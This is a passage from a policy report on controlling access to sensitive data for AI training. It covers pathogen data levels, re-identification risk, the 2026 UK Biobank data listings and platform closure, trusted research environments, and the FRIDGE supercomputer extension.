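Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write rules that sort data into levels by objective features, such as the virus family, the traits an experiment observes and how much data it collects. A project's lead scientist would assign a level before collecting any data. An institutional or regional committee would then review that decision by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the most concerning types of experiment.

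A scientist who disagreed with a ruling could appeal to an independent body. This part of the plan responds to complaints about NIH's controls on human genetic data. NIH committees can take months to decide, some applicants have found their decisions arbitrary, and appealing is difficult or impossible.

Another reason not to leave the job to NIH is that it funds the scientists it would regulate and may be too close to them. Many of its rules also apply only to institutions that take its money, whereas the Board's would cover private companies too. Bloomfield and colleagues would still have NIH write a first version if Congress is slow to act.

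The Board would govern only newly created data, which leaves a gap for governments with large archives. A public laboratory may hold years of unpublished measurements that would count as BDL-3 if someone produced them today. The custodian of those measurements would have to decide for itself whether to apply the levels.

### Would the levels slow the response to an outbreak?

Data on a new virus are most valuable in the first weeks of an outbreak, when nobody knows how bad the outbreak will be. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, presents a hypothetical in which the levels were in force in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells, and vaccine teams at Moderna and BioNTech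 were using the results to choose their candidates. The World Health Organization did not declare a pandemic until March. Under the levels, much of that early research could have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4.

Bloomfield and colleagues address this with an exemption for significant outbreaks. The blog post calls the exemption welcome but unlikely to work quickly enough. A panel of experts would have had to decide that an unfamiliar respiratory virus was serious before the evidence was available, and the panel might not have met yet. Even a modest delay could have held up vaccines and diagnostic tests.

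The objection is strongest against an exemption that needs a committee's approval. A government could instead set the trigger in advance, so that restrictions lapse automatically when, for example, health authorities report a cluster of unexplained human infections. The committee would decide later whether to restore the restrictions. Such a rule would produce false alarms, and data released during one would stay public, so the trigger shouldn't be too sensitive. The delay would also depend on the data's level. A first genome would be BDL-1, which requires only managed access, and a well-run system could grant that within hours.

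### Public data, other countries and vague rules

Another objection is that much of the data is already online and can't be recalled. This is largely true of BDL-1, since public databases hold millions of viral sequences, but less true of the higher levels. The National Academies found that few of those sequences come with detailed measurements of infectivity or immune evasion, and that even for the virus that causes COVID-19, such measurements covered only a small fraction of possible mutations. Most of the data that would belong in the top levels may not exist yet, so a rule limited to new data could still cover much of it. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the framework, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access but that "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

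Controls in one country also do little if laboratories elsewhere publish the same kind of data. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. They expect agreement because no country gains from the spread of these abilities, and they cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent for cooperation on data. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because checking what data a partner is keeping and what it trains on is much harder than checking whether it has published what it promised to share. *The time window before biological AI spreads* makes the related point that outsiders cannot easily judge what a model can do when a state controls the dataset it was trained on.

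National controls could still help against some threats even if other countries don't adopt them, though they are more useful against terrorists than against states. Functional data are expensive and take expertise to produce, so a small group that cannot download them may have no other way to get them, while a rival government can run the experiments itself.

The last objection is that the categories are vague. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US policy for requiring scientists to judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, because different people will judge differently. Yet they use the same phrase in all their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4. They reply that the levels are a first draft, which the Board would translate into precise technical rules.

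A rule precise enough for any clerk to apply will often catch harmless data. In *Deep Ignorance*, a keyword rule flagged 9.36% of the documents in the final stage of training. O'Brien and colleagues then had a small AI model read the flagged documents, and it cleared almost half of them, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. One way to limit this problem is to apply the simple rule first and have an expert review whatever it catches, with a deadline so that the review doesn't become a ban in practice.

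Even a well-drafted set of levels would be only one barrier among several. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), places data governance alongside controls on AI models and the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

### Nuclear, chemical, cyber and geospatial data

The reasoning behind the levels applies to other fields more easily than the levels themselves do. In any field, a custodian can start with a feared outcome, work back to the model abilities that would make it more likely, and then identify the data that would teach those abilities. O'Brien and colleagues say their filtering method could work in other domains, though they tested it only on biology. Fields differ in how much the data contribute to the harm and how easy it is to separate dangerous data from the rest.

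Nuclear data is the easiest to sort because governments did it long ago, and nobody has to predict what a model might learn from it. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about weapon design and the production of fissile material as soon as it exists, even if no official has classified it. Building a bomb also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which no dataset can supply, so controls on materials provide much of the protection. Much of the sensitive data is classified and belongs in a secure enclave if anyone trains on it at all.

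Chemical weapons likewise require materials, and their effects don't spread between people as an infection does. But the dangerous data are harder to separate from the useful data. Regulators and drug companies collect toxicity measurements to keep dangerous substances out of medicines and consumer products, and a model that predicts toxicity could also help someone looking for poisons. Withholding all such data would make medicines less safe. A scheme for chemistry would probably have to leave most toxicity data open and focus its restrictions on the few classes of compound with a history as weapons.

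How dangerous cyber data is depends more on timing than on subject. A report of an unpatched flaw in widely used software is dangerous, but it becomes much less so once most users have installed the fix, and it can then be used to teach defenders. The level assigned to such data should therefore have an expiry date. The assumption that a model gains abilities mainly from data on the same subject is also less safe here. Finding flaws takes general skill at reading code, which a model can learn from ordinary programs, so withholding government records of flaws might limit a model less than withholding viral data limits a biological one.

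Geospatial data, such as maps, satellite images and location records, are mostly facts about particular places. As with health records, the danger is usually that they disclose a specific fact, such as the position of a military unit or the weak point in a power grid, so removing the sensitive parts works fairly well. A mapping agency can blur a site or reduce the resolution and leave the rest of the map useful for training. Deciding what to blur is harder, because a location that seems harmless by itself can reveal something sensitive when combined with other data.

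### When harmless items add up

In 2018 analysts noticed that a public map from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases. The map combined the routes of millions of runs and bicycle rides. No single run was secret, but in places where foreign soldiers were almost the only users, the combined routes traced the roads and perimeters of their camps.

US classification policy has a rule for such cases. Under Executive Order 13526 (2009), officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that meets the standard for secrecy and that the separate items do not reveal. The same logic applies to training. Let *H* be a model's score on a hazardous task, and let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be two datasets. The danger is that

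*H*(*B* + *D*₁ + *D*₂) − *H*(*B*) > [*H*(*B* + *D*₁) − *H*(*B*)] + [*H*(*B* + *D*₂) − *H*(*B*)]

Two datasets can together add more hazardous ability to a model than the sum of what each adds alone. A custodian who reviews them one at a time could approve both and miss the problem. Training makes this more likely than ordinary publication does, because a developer can combine thousands of sources without anyone having to notice how they fit together.

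The biosecurity framework partly addresses the risk from combining or accumulating data. It assigns a higher level to a viral sequence joined to information about its effects than to the sequence alone, and the Board could set thresholds for the quantity of data. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest monitoring for users who request unusual combinations of datasets. But a developer who can collect smaller batches from several custodians can easily evade a quantity threshold, because each custodian sees only its own share.

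An overcautious official could also use the compilation rule to refuse every request, because almost any large dataset might reveal something when combined with another. The US rule guards against this by requiring the combination to reveal a specific connection that the separate items do not. A custodian deciding whether to allow training could likewise require a named ability or fact that the combination would expose, preferably confirmed by a small ablation that trains on each dataset alone and then on both. To know which combinations to test, the custodian needs a list of the data the developer already holds, including data from other public bodies. A health ministry, for example, would need to know whether the developer has the mapping agency's records.

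## Handing over copies by open release or tiered licence

Open release and tiered licensing both give the developer its own copy of the data, which the custodian can no longer physically control. This suits developers, who can train on their own machines and start from whatever model they already have.

### What an open licence permits

An open licence gives everyone standing permission to use the data. Britain's Open Government Licence, which covers most of gov.uk, lets anyone copy, adapt and sell the material if they acknowledge the source. Nobody has to apply or explain their purpose, so a developer can train a model on the data without telling the custodian. The licence excludes personal data, so a department that publishes someone's medical history by mistake can't use the licence to justify the disclosure.

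Open release helps outsiders check a model. If the training data are public, a second team can train on the same records and see whether it gets the same result. It can also look for patients who appear in both the training and test data, an overlap that would inflate the model's score. Small developers also benefit, because they get the same file on the same day as the largest company, without paying lawyers or security auditors. The large company will probably still gain more, because it has more computing power and more data to combine with the file.

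Nobody can undo an open release. The Open Government Licence is perpetual, so a custodian that withdraws a file can refuse new requests but can't end the rights of people who already have it, and it usually doesn't know who they are. In August 2016 Australia's health department published billing records for a sample of about 2.9 million people, after encrypting the identity numbers of patients and doctors. Researchers at the University of Melbourne soon decrypted the doctors' numbers. The department took the file down in September, but this didn't affect the copies people had already downloaded. The following year the same researchers showed that they could identify individual patients from known facts, such as the dates on which women had given birth.

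### How linking datasets identifies people

The Melbourne researchers identified patients by linkage, which means matching records without names to facts about named people from another source. The best-known case dates from the 1990s, when a Massachusetts agency gave researchers the hospital records of state employees with the names removed. For $20, Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the city of Cambridge's voter list, which gave each voter's name, address, sex and date of birth. Six people on the list shared a date of birth with the state's governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and only one lived in Weld's postcode area, so Sweeney could tell which hospital records were the governor's.

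The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones later pointed out that the voter list left out many of the city's adults, so an unlisted man could have matched Weld on all three details. Sweeney could be confident of the match mainly because newspapers had reported the governor's hospital stay.

A rough calculation shows how few facts it takes. Suppose a dataset describes *n* people, and each fact that a snooper knows is true of a fraction *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on of them. If the facts are unrelated, the number of people who fit all of them by chance is about

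*m* = *n* × *f*₁ × *f*₂ × …

UK Biobank is a British health study of 500,000 volunteers born over about 34 years. Its data could include each volunteer's sex and month and year of birth, according to a minister's statement in Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026). There are about 816 possible combinations of these, each shared by an average of 613 volunteers. If the snooper also knows that the target had an operation that 5% of volunteers have had, an average of 31 volunteers match. If the snooper also knows in which month of the past 20 years the operation took place, *m* falls to 0.13, and a record that fits is probably the right one.

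That assumes the snooper knows the target took part in the study. A snooper who doesn't know this has to allow for everyone in Britain of the same generation, about 23 million people, of whom about six would fit the same facts by chance. A matching record would belong to the target only about one time in seven.

Custodians make linkage harder by removing or blurring details. UK Biobank withholds rare occupations and blurs the faces in brain scans, according to its Oversight Committee's report (UK Biobank, 2026). A researcher can have a volunteer's location as a one-kilometre square or as a small census district, but never both, because the area where the two overlap may contain only a few homes. A genome is harder to protect in this way because it is unique. Identifying someone from it requires a second sequence with a name attached, so UK Biobank advises volunteers to be careful about joining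 other large genetic databases.

UK Biobank knows of no case in 14 years in which anyone identified a volunteer without that person's help. This is only partly reassuring, since someone who did it secretly would have no reason to report it. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, said two data points can be enough to identify someone, citing a demonstration by the Guardian. UK Biobank points out that the volunteer cooperated, but a colleague or former partner may already know the same sort of facts. The Oversight Committee wrote that the whole subject lacks hard evidence, and it wants outside research that takes newer AI models into account.

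### How a tiered licence works

UK Biobank supplied data under licence for 12 years, and its procedures are typical of this approach. It is a charity rather than a government body, but public bodies help fund it and the NHS gives it health records.

To apply, an institution has to show a record of genuine health research, and it can't be in a country under UK, US or EU sanctions. Its researchers then describe the project, the data they need and why the work is in the public interest. At NIH, a committee also compares the proposed use with what participants consented to, because someone who agreed to cancer research may not have agreed to other uses.

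The custodian then vets the applicants. UK Biobank's staff check each researcher's background and run the names through sanctions software. Vetting can catch impostors, but an honest researcher could pass and later share a password.

Next, the institution signs a data use agreement, which sets the conditions. UK Biobank calls its version a Material Transfer Agreement and does not negotiate the terms. The institution may use the data only for the approved project, must keep them secure, and may not sell them or pass them on. Because the institution signs, the custodian can hold an organisation with money and a reputation responsible. A contract that allows AI training should also specify who may keep the trained model, as NIH's rules on genomic data do.

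UK Biobank gives each project a different set of made-up ID numbers for the volunteers, so two teams can't easily merge their files. If a file leaks, staff can use the numbers to find out which project received it.

Auditing relies heavily on what recipients report. Each institution files an annual statement that it is keeping to the contract. UK Biobank also compares publications and patents with the approved project, and checks their authors against the list of registered researchers. These checks work fairly well for academics, who want to publish, but they could miss a company that secretly trained a commercial model on the data and published nothing.

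When the project ends, usually after three years, the institution has to delete its copy and confirm the deletion. A custodian can inspect a server, but it can't prove that nobody kept a backup. Deleting the data also doesn't change any model already trained on them.

### What "controlled" means in Britain and at NIH

The UK Data Service, which supplies social and economic data to researchers, has three levels of access: open, safeguarded and controlled. NIH's "controlled access" is more like the safeguarded level than the controlled one.

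| Level | Who can use the data | Where the data go |
|---|---|---|
| UK Data Service: open | Anyone | The user's own machine |
| UK Data Service: safeguarded | Registered users who accept a licence, sometimes with the data owner's permission | The user's own machine |
| UK Data Service: controlled | Trained and accredited researchers with an approved project | Nowhere; users work in the service's secure system |
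| NIH: controlled access | Approved researchers whose institution has signed the agreement | The user's own system or a cloud service |

NIH usually lets developers train on its controlled data using their own hardware, but the UK Data Service doesn't. Since January 2025, NIH has required recipients' systems to meet a US government security standard. The standard helps keep out hackers but does little to stop misuse by approved users. Meeting it also costs money, so small developers compete on less equal terms than they would under open release.

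### Synthetic data as a lower tier

A custodian that can't release real records may be able to release synthetic ones generated by a statistical model. *It does what it says on the tin* (Raab, 2026) lists four uses for them: replacing the real data in research, planning a study, teaching, and writing code that will later run in a TRE.

How much a model could learn from synthetic data depends on how the custodian makes them. Low-fidelity data copy the format of the real records and perhaps how common each value is. If 8% of the real patients have diabetes, about 8% of the artificial ones will too, but which ones have it will be unrelated to age or weight. Such records are enough for debugging code, but a medical model trained on them would be useless. High-fidelity data also preserve relationships between variables. This makes them more useful but also riskier, because the generator has to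 learn those relationships from real people's records and may reveal something about those people. Raab found that statistical agencies have released very little high-fidelity synthetic data outside a TRE.

Raab proposes a safer way to preserve some relationships. The custodian counts how many people fall into each combination of two variables, such as age group and occupation, then raises every count to the next multiple of ten, so 0 to 9 becomes 10 and 10 to 19 becomes 20. Changing every count helps stop people from learning about individuals by subtracting one table from another. If one table shows 43 widows in a district and another, which leaves out servants, shows 42, the difference reveals that exactly one widow is a servant. After rounding, both tables show 50.

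An algorithm called iterative proportional fitting then turns the tables into artificial people. It starts by giving every combination of the variables' values the same probability. It scales these probabilities to match the first table, then the second, and so on, repeating the cycle until they hardly change. The custodian can draw any number of artificial records from the result.

Raab tried the method on 51,064 heads of household from Edinburgh's 1901 census. With only 11 variables, the full table had over 50 million cells, near the limit of a modest laptop. Hospital histories with thousands of possible codes would be far harder. A model trained on the output would also be unlikely to discover relationships beyond those in the tables that the custodian chose to keep. Synthetic data are therefore good for preparing a training project but a poor replacement for the real records. They are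 even less suitable for dangerous pathogen data, because realistic artificial sequences could teach a model much the same skills as real ones.

### Limits on access by country

The United States also restricts access by country. In April 2025, NIH barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from using its controlled-access data. The same month, a Justice Department rule took effect that limits transfers of bulk personal data about Americans to those countries and to people or companies with close ties to them. The rule applies to the genomes of more than 100 people or the health data of more than 10,000, even if the sender has removed the names.

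The rule bans sales and licences of such data to these recipients. For most types of data, it allows employment, supplier and investment agreements that would give them access, provided the company meets set security requirements. It exempts work under federal grants and contracts, so NIH's ban restricts some access that the rule does not. The rule also excludes information that is already lawfully public, so it largely does not cover open release.

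In one of the rule's worked examples, a US company trains a chatbot on bulk health data, and the chatbot can reproduce those data in its answers. If the company knowingly sells access to customers covered by the restrictions, the rule treats the sale as a transfer of the data themselves. Some of the rule's auditing and reporting duties began later, on 6 October 2025, and both the rule and NIH's ban were in force at the end of that year.

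Britain relies more on case-by-case decisions. UK Biobank's volunteers consented to use by researchers around the world on equal terms. In the UK government's *Oral statement to Parliament*, made after the sale listings of April 2026, a minister promised new guidance. The Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) in July. It covers government-funded holders of genomic data and includes issues to consider when an application comes from abroad. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) describes the guidance as centred on the Five Safes.

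### UK Biobank's move from downloads to a platform

UK Biobank recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and opened the data to researchers in 2012. At first, each approved team downloaded only the data relevant to a particular question, but in 2016 and 2017 UK Biobank began to allow exploratory projects with broader datasets. By mid-2024, more than 4,000 projects had received copies.

In 2020 UK Biobank began to build its Research Analysis Platform, an online service similar to a TRE, mainly because the whole genomes of 500,000 people were too large to download. The platform opened to all researchers in September 2021. Researchers could not take genomes out of it, but they could still download most of the other data.

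In 2024 UK Biobank made the platform the default. New projects had to work there, and by the end of August UK Biobank had blocked downloads of the data files it supplied. About 3,000 existing projects could keep their copies until their contracts ended. Imaging researchers objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed, so UK Biobank created a process for exemptions.

Researchers have to take their results away to publish them, so the platform let them download files they had created, but nobody checked what those files contained. Someone could open a table of volunteers' records, alter it slightly, save it under a new name and download it as results, even though the contract and the compulsory training forbade this.

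UK Biobank knew about the gap in output checking. In 2025 it agreed with the government and NHS England to keep GP records off the platform until it could check outputs. It was also buying an automated checking system, because it estimated that manual checks would take more than 80 full-time staff. In March 2026, a month before the listings came to light, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) complained that the charity claimed to run a TRE "seemingly without output checking".

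### Three listings and a closure

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace in the Alibaba group. Staff went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered summary statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer records of individual volunteers.

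One seller advertised records of all 500,000 volunteers, including diagnosis codes. Staff posed as a buyer, obtained screenshots and traced them to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate who was not registered on it had exported the data using a colleague's login. Another listing led to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account to gain access.

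The remaining case is still unclear. A screenshot in the listing showed identity numbers from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The hospital then got a dataset from the seller, but the data matched a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank could not explain how the first project's numbers had ended up in the listing. It banned Beijing Chao-Yang and a partner hospital, and said it might revisit the decision when the investigation ended.

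According to the Oversight Committee, people used researchers' accounts in at least two cases and got the data out because outputs weren't checked. Some early news reports had instead said UK Biobank was hacked. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. The committee acknowledged that it relied heavily on what the hospitals said and had little chance to verify it. It was also not fully independent, since three of its five members sat on the charity's board, as UK Biobank explains.

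On 23 April, at the government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone, cutting off analyses already running. By 22 May, 158 of the about 425,000 volunteers whom the charity could contact had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw. Volunteers were most upset about learning of the sale from the news before UK Biobank had written to them.

UK Biobank first expected the closure to end in early May, but its chief executive then announced a phased return from September (Collins, 2026, *UKB-RAP*). Researchers would be unable to download results at first. A manual check with limited capacity would follow later in the year, and an automated one by early 2027.

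In mid-September researchers were still asking when they could regain access to the platform. On 22 October Collins said that an independent security firm had confirmed the platform was secure, but that the government and the bodies that control NHS data still had to approve its return (Caixin, *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查*, 2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a meeting on 16 December, refers to a "staged reopening".

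### Getting the old copies back

Closing the platform had no effect on copies that researchers already held. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before the platform became the default. About 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting their copies after their contracts ended, and about 200 had exemptions that let them keep data outside the platform. In April 2026, about 1,200 projects with downloaded data were still running, and the last should end by April 2027.

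The Oversight Committee wants UK Biobank to obtain the missing confirmations and then audit institutions according to risk, which the contract allows. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* says institutions will regain access only if they have deleted the data from finished projects. That should persuade universities that want to keep using the data, but it gives former users who have lost interest little reason to reply.

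Nobody can recall copies that have reached the open internet. Journals often require researchers to publish their analysis code, and some researchers have accidentally posted volunteers' data along with it. Rocher said that this had happened hundreds of times in the past year and that it was already too late for those data.

Searching the web for stray copies is not very reliable either. In October 2024, after reports that a "race science" group had obtained UK Biobank data, Collins said an extensive investigation had found no evidence of this and the access procedures were working. Digital Health News' *UK Biobank refutes claim that ‘race science’ group accessed data* (2024) reports that the investigation included an outside search of the internet and dark web. In 2026 UK Biobank still had a company monitoring both, but the charity's controls missed the Xianyu listings. The committee's expert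 adviser thought the charity might never have found them without the anonymous email.

### What contracts deter and what they miss

A contract deters misuse if the expected penalty is larger than the gain, or

*pL* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *L* is the loss to someone who is caught and *G* is the gain from misuse. For a research hospital *L* is large, because a ban can end years of work. A temporary employee with a borrowed login has much less at stake, and the contract does not bind that person directly.

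Misuse is hard to detect once the data are on someone else's machine. The custodian usually finds out only if the person misusing the data publishes something, advertises the data or has a colleague who reports it. The Xianyu sellers advertised to the public, and still only a tip-off exposed them. A developer who quietly trained a model on a copy that should have been deleted would be much harder to catch. The harm could also spread beyond the licensee. The Oversight Committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that people could prompt a model trained on volunteers' records to reproduce them, and the people prompting it would never have signed a contract with UK Biobank.

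A country ban like NIH's would have kept out the hospitals linked to the three listings. It would also have excluded many honest researchers, possibly including the one who reported the sale. And it would not stop careless researchers in permitted countries from posting data with their code.

A Nature article quoted in the Open Access Tracking Project's *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026) concludes that vetting people and institutions is not enough. It calls for an international agreement that combines real-time auditing with legal accountability and sanctions. Real-time auditing is hard when thousands of institutions hold their own copies, so the proposal works best if the data stay in one place. Even then, according to the article, an authorised user could misuse the data.

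Defenders of wide access point to the science it has produced. John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on UK Biobank's access committee, told the Science Media Centre that researchers had published more than 18,000 papers using its data. He argued that excessive restriction also harms patients by delaying discoveries in ways nobody sees. Researchers in poorer countries may have the most to lose from restriction. Progress Educational Trust's *200000 whole genomes sequenced by UK Biobank available to researchers* quotes Omar Yaxmehen Bello-Chavolla of Mexico's National Institute for Geriatrics, who called this type of availability "crucial" for them.

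The 18,000 papers are good evidence for giving researchers wide access, but weaker evidence for letting them download the data. Researchers around the world have studied UK Biobank's whole genomes, which never left the platform. In 2012 the charity had a reasonable case for handing out copies, because the Oversight Committee found that the technology behind today's secure platforms was not yet available. That case is less convincing after September 2021. The platform was open to everyone by then, but downloads of most other data continued for almost three years.

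Medical imaging is the hardest case and the work that most resembles AI training. Louise Thomas, an imaging researcher at the University of Westminster who acknowledged a personal interest, said that models for analysing scans can take months to develop and run, even on a graphics processor, and that this isn't feasible on the platform. Thomas warned that the work would stop without an exemption. A custodian that wants such models must either provide a platform that can train them or keep giving copies to a few teams.

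## Training inside a trusted research environment

Most trusted research environments (TREs), like UK Biobank's platform, are poorly suited to training large models because custodians built them for epidemiologists who want a table or a chart. The NHS calls its TREs "secure data environments".

### One project from application to export

Suppose a start-up and a university hospital want to train a model that predicts heart failure a year in advance from GP and hospital records. The TRE first applies "safe people" by accrediting the researchers. Each researcher takes a confidentiality course and signs the TRE's terms, and their employers sign a contract with the custodian. Each researcher then gets a personal account, usually with a second login step such as a code sent to a phone.

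Under "safe projects", a committee decides whether the public benefit justifies the use. In Scotland, health applications go to a first-tier review, a panel meeting or the full committee. The Scottish register, HSC-PBPP's *HSC PBPP Approved Applications with Lay Summaries March 2026* (2026), includes a University of Edinburgh project to predict dementia from brain images, which reviewers approved with conditions. But a committee that approves "research into heart failure" has not decided whether the start-up may sell the resulting model.

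"Safe data" applies when staff prepare the extract. They remove names and addresses, replace NHS numbers with codes, link each patient's records and leave out what the project doesn't need. The SAIL Databank in Wales divides this work so nobody holds everything. A hospital sends names and dates of birth to a separate trusted body, which returns a code for each person. The hospital sends the medical details to SAIL, which joins them using the codes. The resulting records are pseudonymised, meaning they carry no names but each still describes one person.

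Leaving out unneeded data is harder when training a model than in ordinary research. An epidemiologist can list the 30 variables a study needs, but the start-up wants every diagnosis, drug and test because the model is supposed to discover which ones matter. For pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that a TRE should, where feasible, store features derived from a genome, such as counts of short stretches of sequence, instead of the genome itself. This reduces the potential for misuse but also leaves the model with less information to learn from.

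"Safe settings" covers the next three steps. The researchers log in to a workspace on the TRE's servers, where they can't reach the internet or copy files to their own machines. They submit their code and any other files to staff, who scan them and decide whether to allow them into the workspace. Then the researchers start the training run, monitor the error and save copies of the model, all inside the workspace.

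Some TREs also monitor accounts for unusual behaviour, such as a user suddenly reading far more records than usual. This monitoring is less helpful during training, because the training program reads every record in the extract, often many times. A custodian would have to look for other signs, such as a run that uses tables outside the approved project.

"Safe outputs" applies when researchers ask to take something out of the environment. If a table shows three people in a small district with a rare disease, a neighbour might recognise them, so many services withhold any count below a threshold such as ten. The start-up asks for a table of accuracy scores and the trained weights. Staff can check the table this way, but the weights contain no counts to check, so they need separate rules on model export.

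### Browsing records or sending code

TREs differ in how much of the data researchers can see. They usually provide a remote desktop, which shows the TRE's workspace on the researcher's own screen. SAIL and the NHS England Secure Data Environment work this way, and approved researchers can browse tables of pseudonymised records.

OpenSAFELY, which covers GP records in England, does not let researchers see the records. According to the University of Oxford, researchers write their code on dummy data with the same structure as the real data, then submit it to run automatically on the real records. The records stay in the data centres of TPP and EMIS, the two companies that supply most GP record systems. According to the design paper, *OpenSAFELY*, this gives the platform access to the full GP records of more than 99% of England's population.

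OpenSAFELY's public *Event log* lists every job request with the project, the user, the time and whether it succeeded. One entry from September 2025 shows a University of Bristol study of illness after COVID-19 with 836 of its 896 jobs finished. OpenSAFELY also requires researchers to publish all their analysis code.

| | Remote desktop | OpenSAFELY |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers see | Pseudonymised records | Dummy records, then checked results |
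| Who starts the code on real data | The researcher, interactively | An automated system |
| Who can see the log of jobs | Usually only the custodian | Anyone |
| Main advantage for training | Developers can find and fix problems quickly | Developers can't look up a particular patient |
| Main drawback for training | Someone could browse records or photograph the screen | Debugging is slower and the code becomes public |

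The remote desktop is more convenient than OpenSAFELY for developing a model. If training stalls because half the blood pressure readings are in the wrong units, a developer who can open the table may notice in minutes. With OpenSAFELY, the developer has to guess the cause, write a test for it, submit the test and wait. Dummy data rarely reproduce such problems.

OpenSAFELY offers better protection against curious or dishonest users, and its public log lets outsiders check that the work matches the approved purpose. However, the log only helps if someone reads it, and malicious code can look ordinary. A company may also refuse to publish training code that it considers a trade secret. Because the two suppliers hold their records separately, training one model on all of them would require a method that works across sites.

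### Why large training runs strain a TRE

The computation needed for training is roughly

*C* ≈ 6*NT*

where *N* is the number of weights and *T* is the number of items, such as diagnosis codes, that the model processes. Sun and colleagues' 160-million-weight model took about 16 hours on one A100 processor. A model with 7 billion weights is 44 times larger. If it also trains on 44 times as many codes, it needs about 1,900 times the computation, which would take the same processor three and a half years. Sixty-four processors could finish in about 20 days if they shared the work perfectly.

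One graphics processor (GPU) could not hold the larger model anyway. During training, each weight typically takes up about 16 bytes of memory, because the program also stores its gradient and some running averages. Seven billion weights therefore need about 112 gigabytes, and the largest A100 GPU has 80. The developer has to split the model across several GPUs that exchange data constantly over a very fast network. Few TREs have that equipment, and a custodian that bought it for one project might leave it idle afterwards.

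Fine-tuning an existing model would avoid most of this cost, but the developer would have to bring in the model's weights, which a custodian has several reasons to ban. Some file formats can hide a program that runs when someone opens the file. Staff can't inspect billions of numbers for anything harmful. And if the model later outputs a patient's details, it may be hard to tell whether it learned them inside the TRE or before.

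A complete ban is a cruder response than these worries require. File formats that store only numbers remove the risk of a hidden program, and a workspace without an internet connection limits the harm a bad model could do. A custodian could also vet a few open models once and keep them inside for every project to use. That would not help a company whose best model is secret, because to use that model inside, the company would have to trust the custodian's staff not to copy it.

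Software also causes delays. An AI training program may rely on hundreds of third-party packages, whose authors update them often. Developers in a sealed workspace can't download a missing package themselves, so staff have to approve it. It is better to approve a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs, and use it for the whole project.

Output checking may be the slowest part to improve. Melanie Ivarsson, chief executive of Britain's new Health Data Research Service, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that it is "a very manual process" (*Innovation in the NHS*, 2026). She wants to test whether software could do some of it. Software can already find small counts in a table, but a training project also produces error messages, sample predictions and saved models, any of which could contain someone's personal details.

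### FRIDGE and the national supercomputers

Britain has the GPUs for large training runs, but they are not in its trusted research environments. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,444 GPUs, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), and the Dawn supercomputer has 1,024, according to the University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*. The two machines make up the AI Research Resource, which serves public researchers, universities and small and medium-sized companies. Projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, so large foreign developers would need another source of computing power.

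The obstacle, as Martin O'Reilly of the Alan Turing Institute puts it, is that "TREs generally aren't supercomputers" and "Supercomputers generally aren't TREs". A project called FRIDGE (Federated Research Infrastructure by Data Governance Extension) tries to get round this by making part of a supercomputer a temporary extension of an existing TRE. O'Reilly (2026), in *FRIDGE*, sets out three steps:

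1. The supercomputer's host cuts off a group of machines from the internet and from other users, then hands control of them to the TRE's operator.
2. The operator sets up the machines as part of its own TRE.
3. The operator opens an encrypted connection between the two parts, which can then communicate only with each other.

The start-up's researchers would keep working in their usual TRE, called the home TRE. They would submit a training job to run on the supercomputer, and the results would return to the home TRE, where staff could check them before anything left. The TRE operator stays in charge of the data and the users while the supercomputer's host supplies the machines, so the two don't need a data sharing agreement.

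However, more organisations have to approve the work. Under UCL-ARC's *FRIDGE Governance Framework*, a TRE operator first has to pass a test deployment, an audit and a simulated attack. Each project then needs permission from both the data provider and the body that allocates supercomputer time. The two bodies consider the project in parallel, which saves time. Researchers also have to complete training before they get access.

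#### The SATRE specification

FRIDGE relies on a common standard, the Standard Architecture for Trusted Research Environments (SATRE), so that a custodian can judge an unfamiliar TRE without starting from scratch. SATRE came out of DARE UK, a British programme for research on sensitive data. It sets mandatory and recommended requirements for information governance, computing and security, data management, and supporting functions. An operator can check its service against each requirement and publish where it falls short.

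A shared standard could save custodians from repeating the same security review. Whether a particular project is worthwhile would still need a separate decision, and a service could meet every security requirement and still have no GPUs.

#### Does it work?

The most detailed test is described in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (2026), for which Watson, Kawafi and colleagues set up FRIDGE on Isambard-AI. Their main problem was the fast network, which saves time by letting machines write directly into each other's memory, bypassing the operating system and its usual security rules. Watson and colleagues therefore gave each job its own numbered channel, and the network's switches block traffic between channels.

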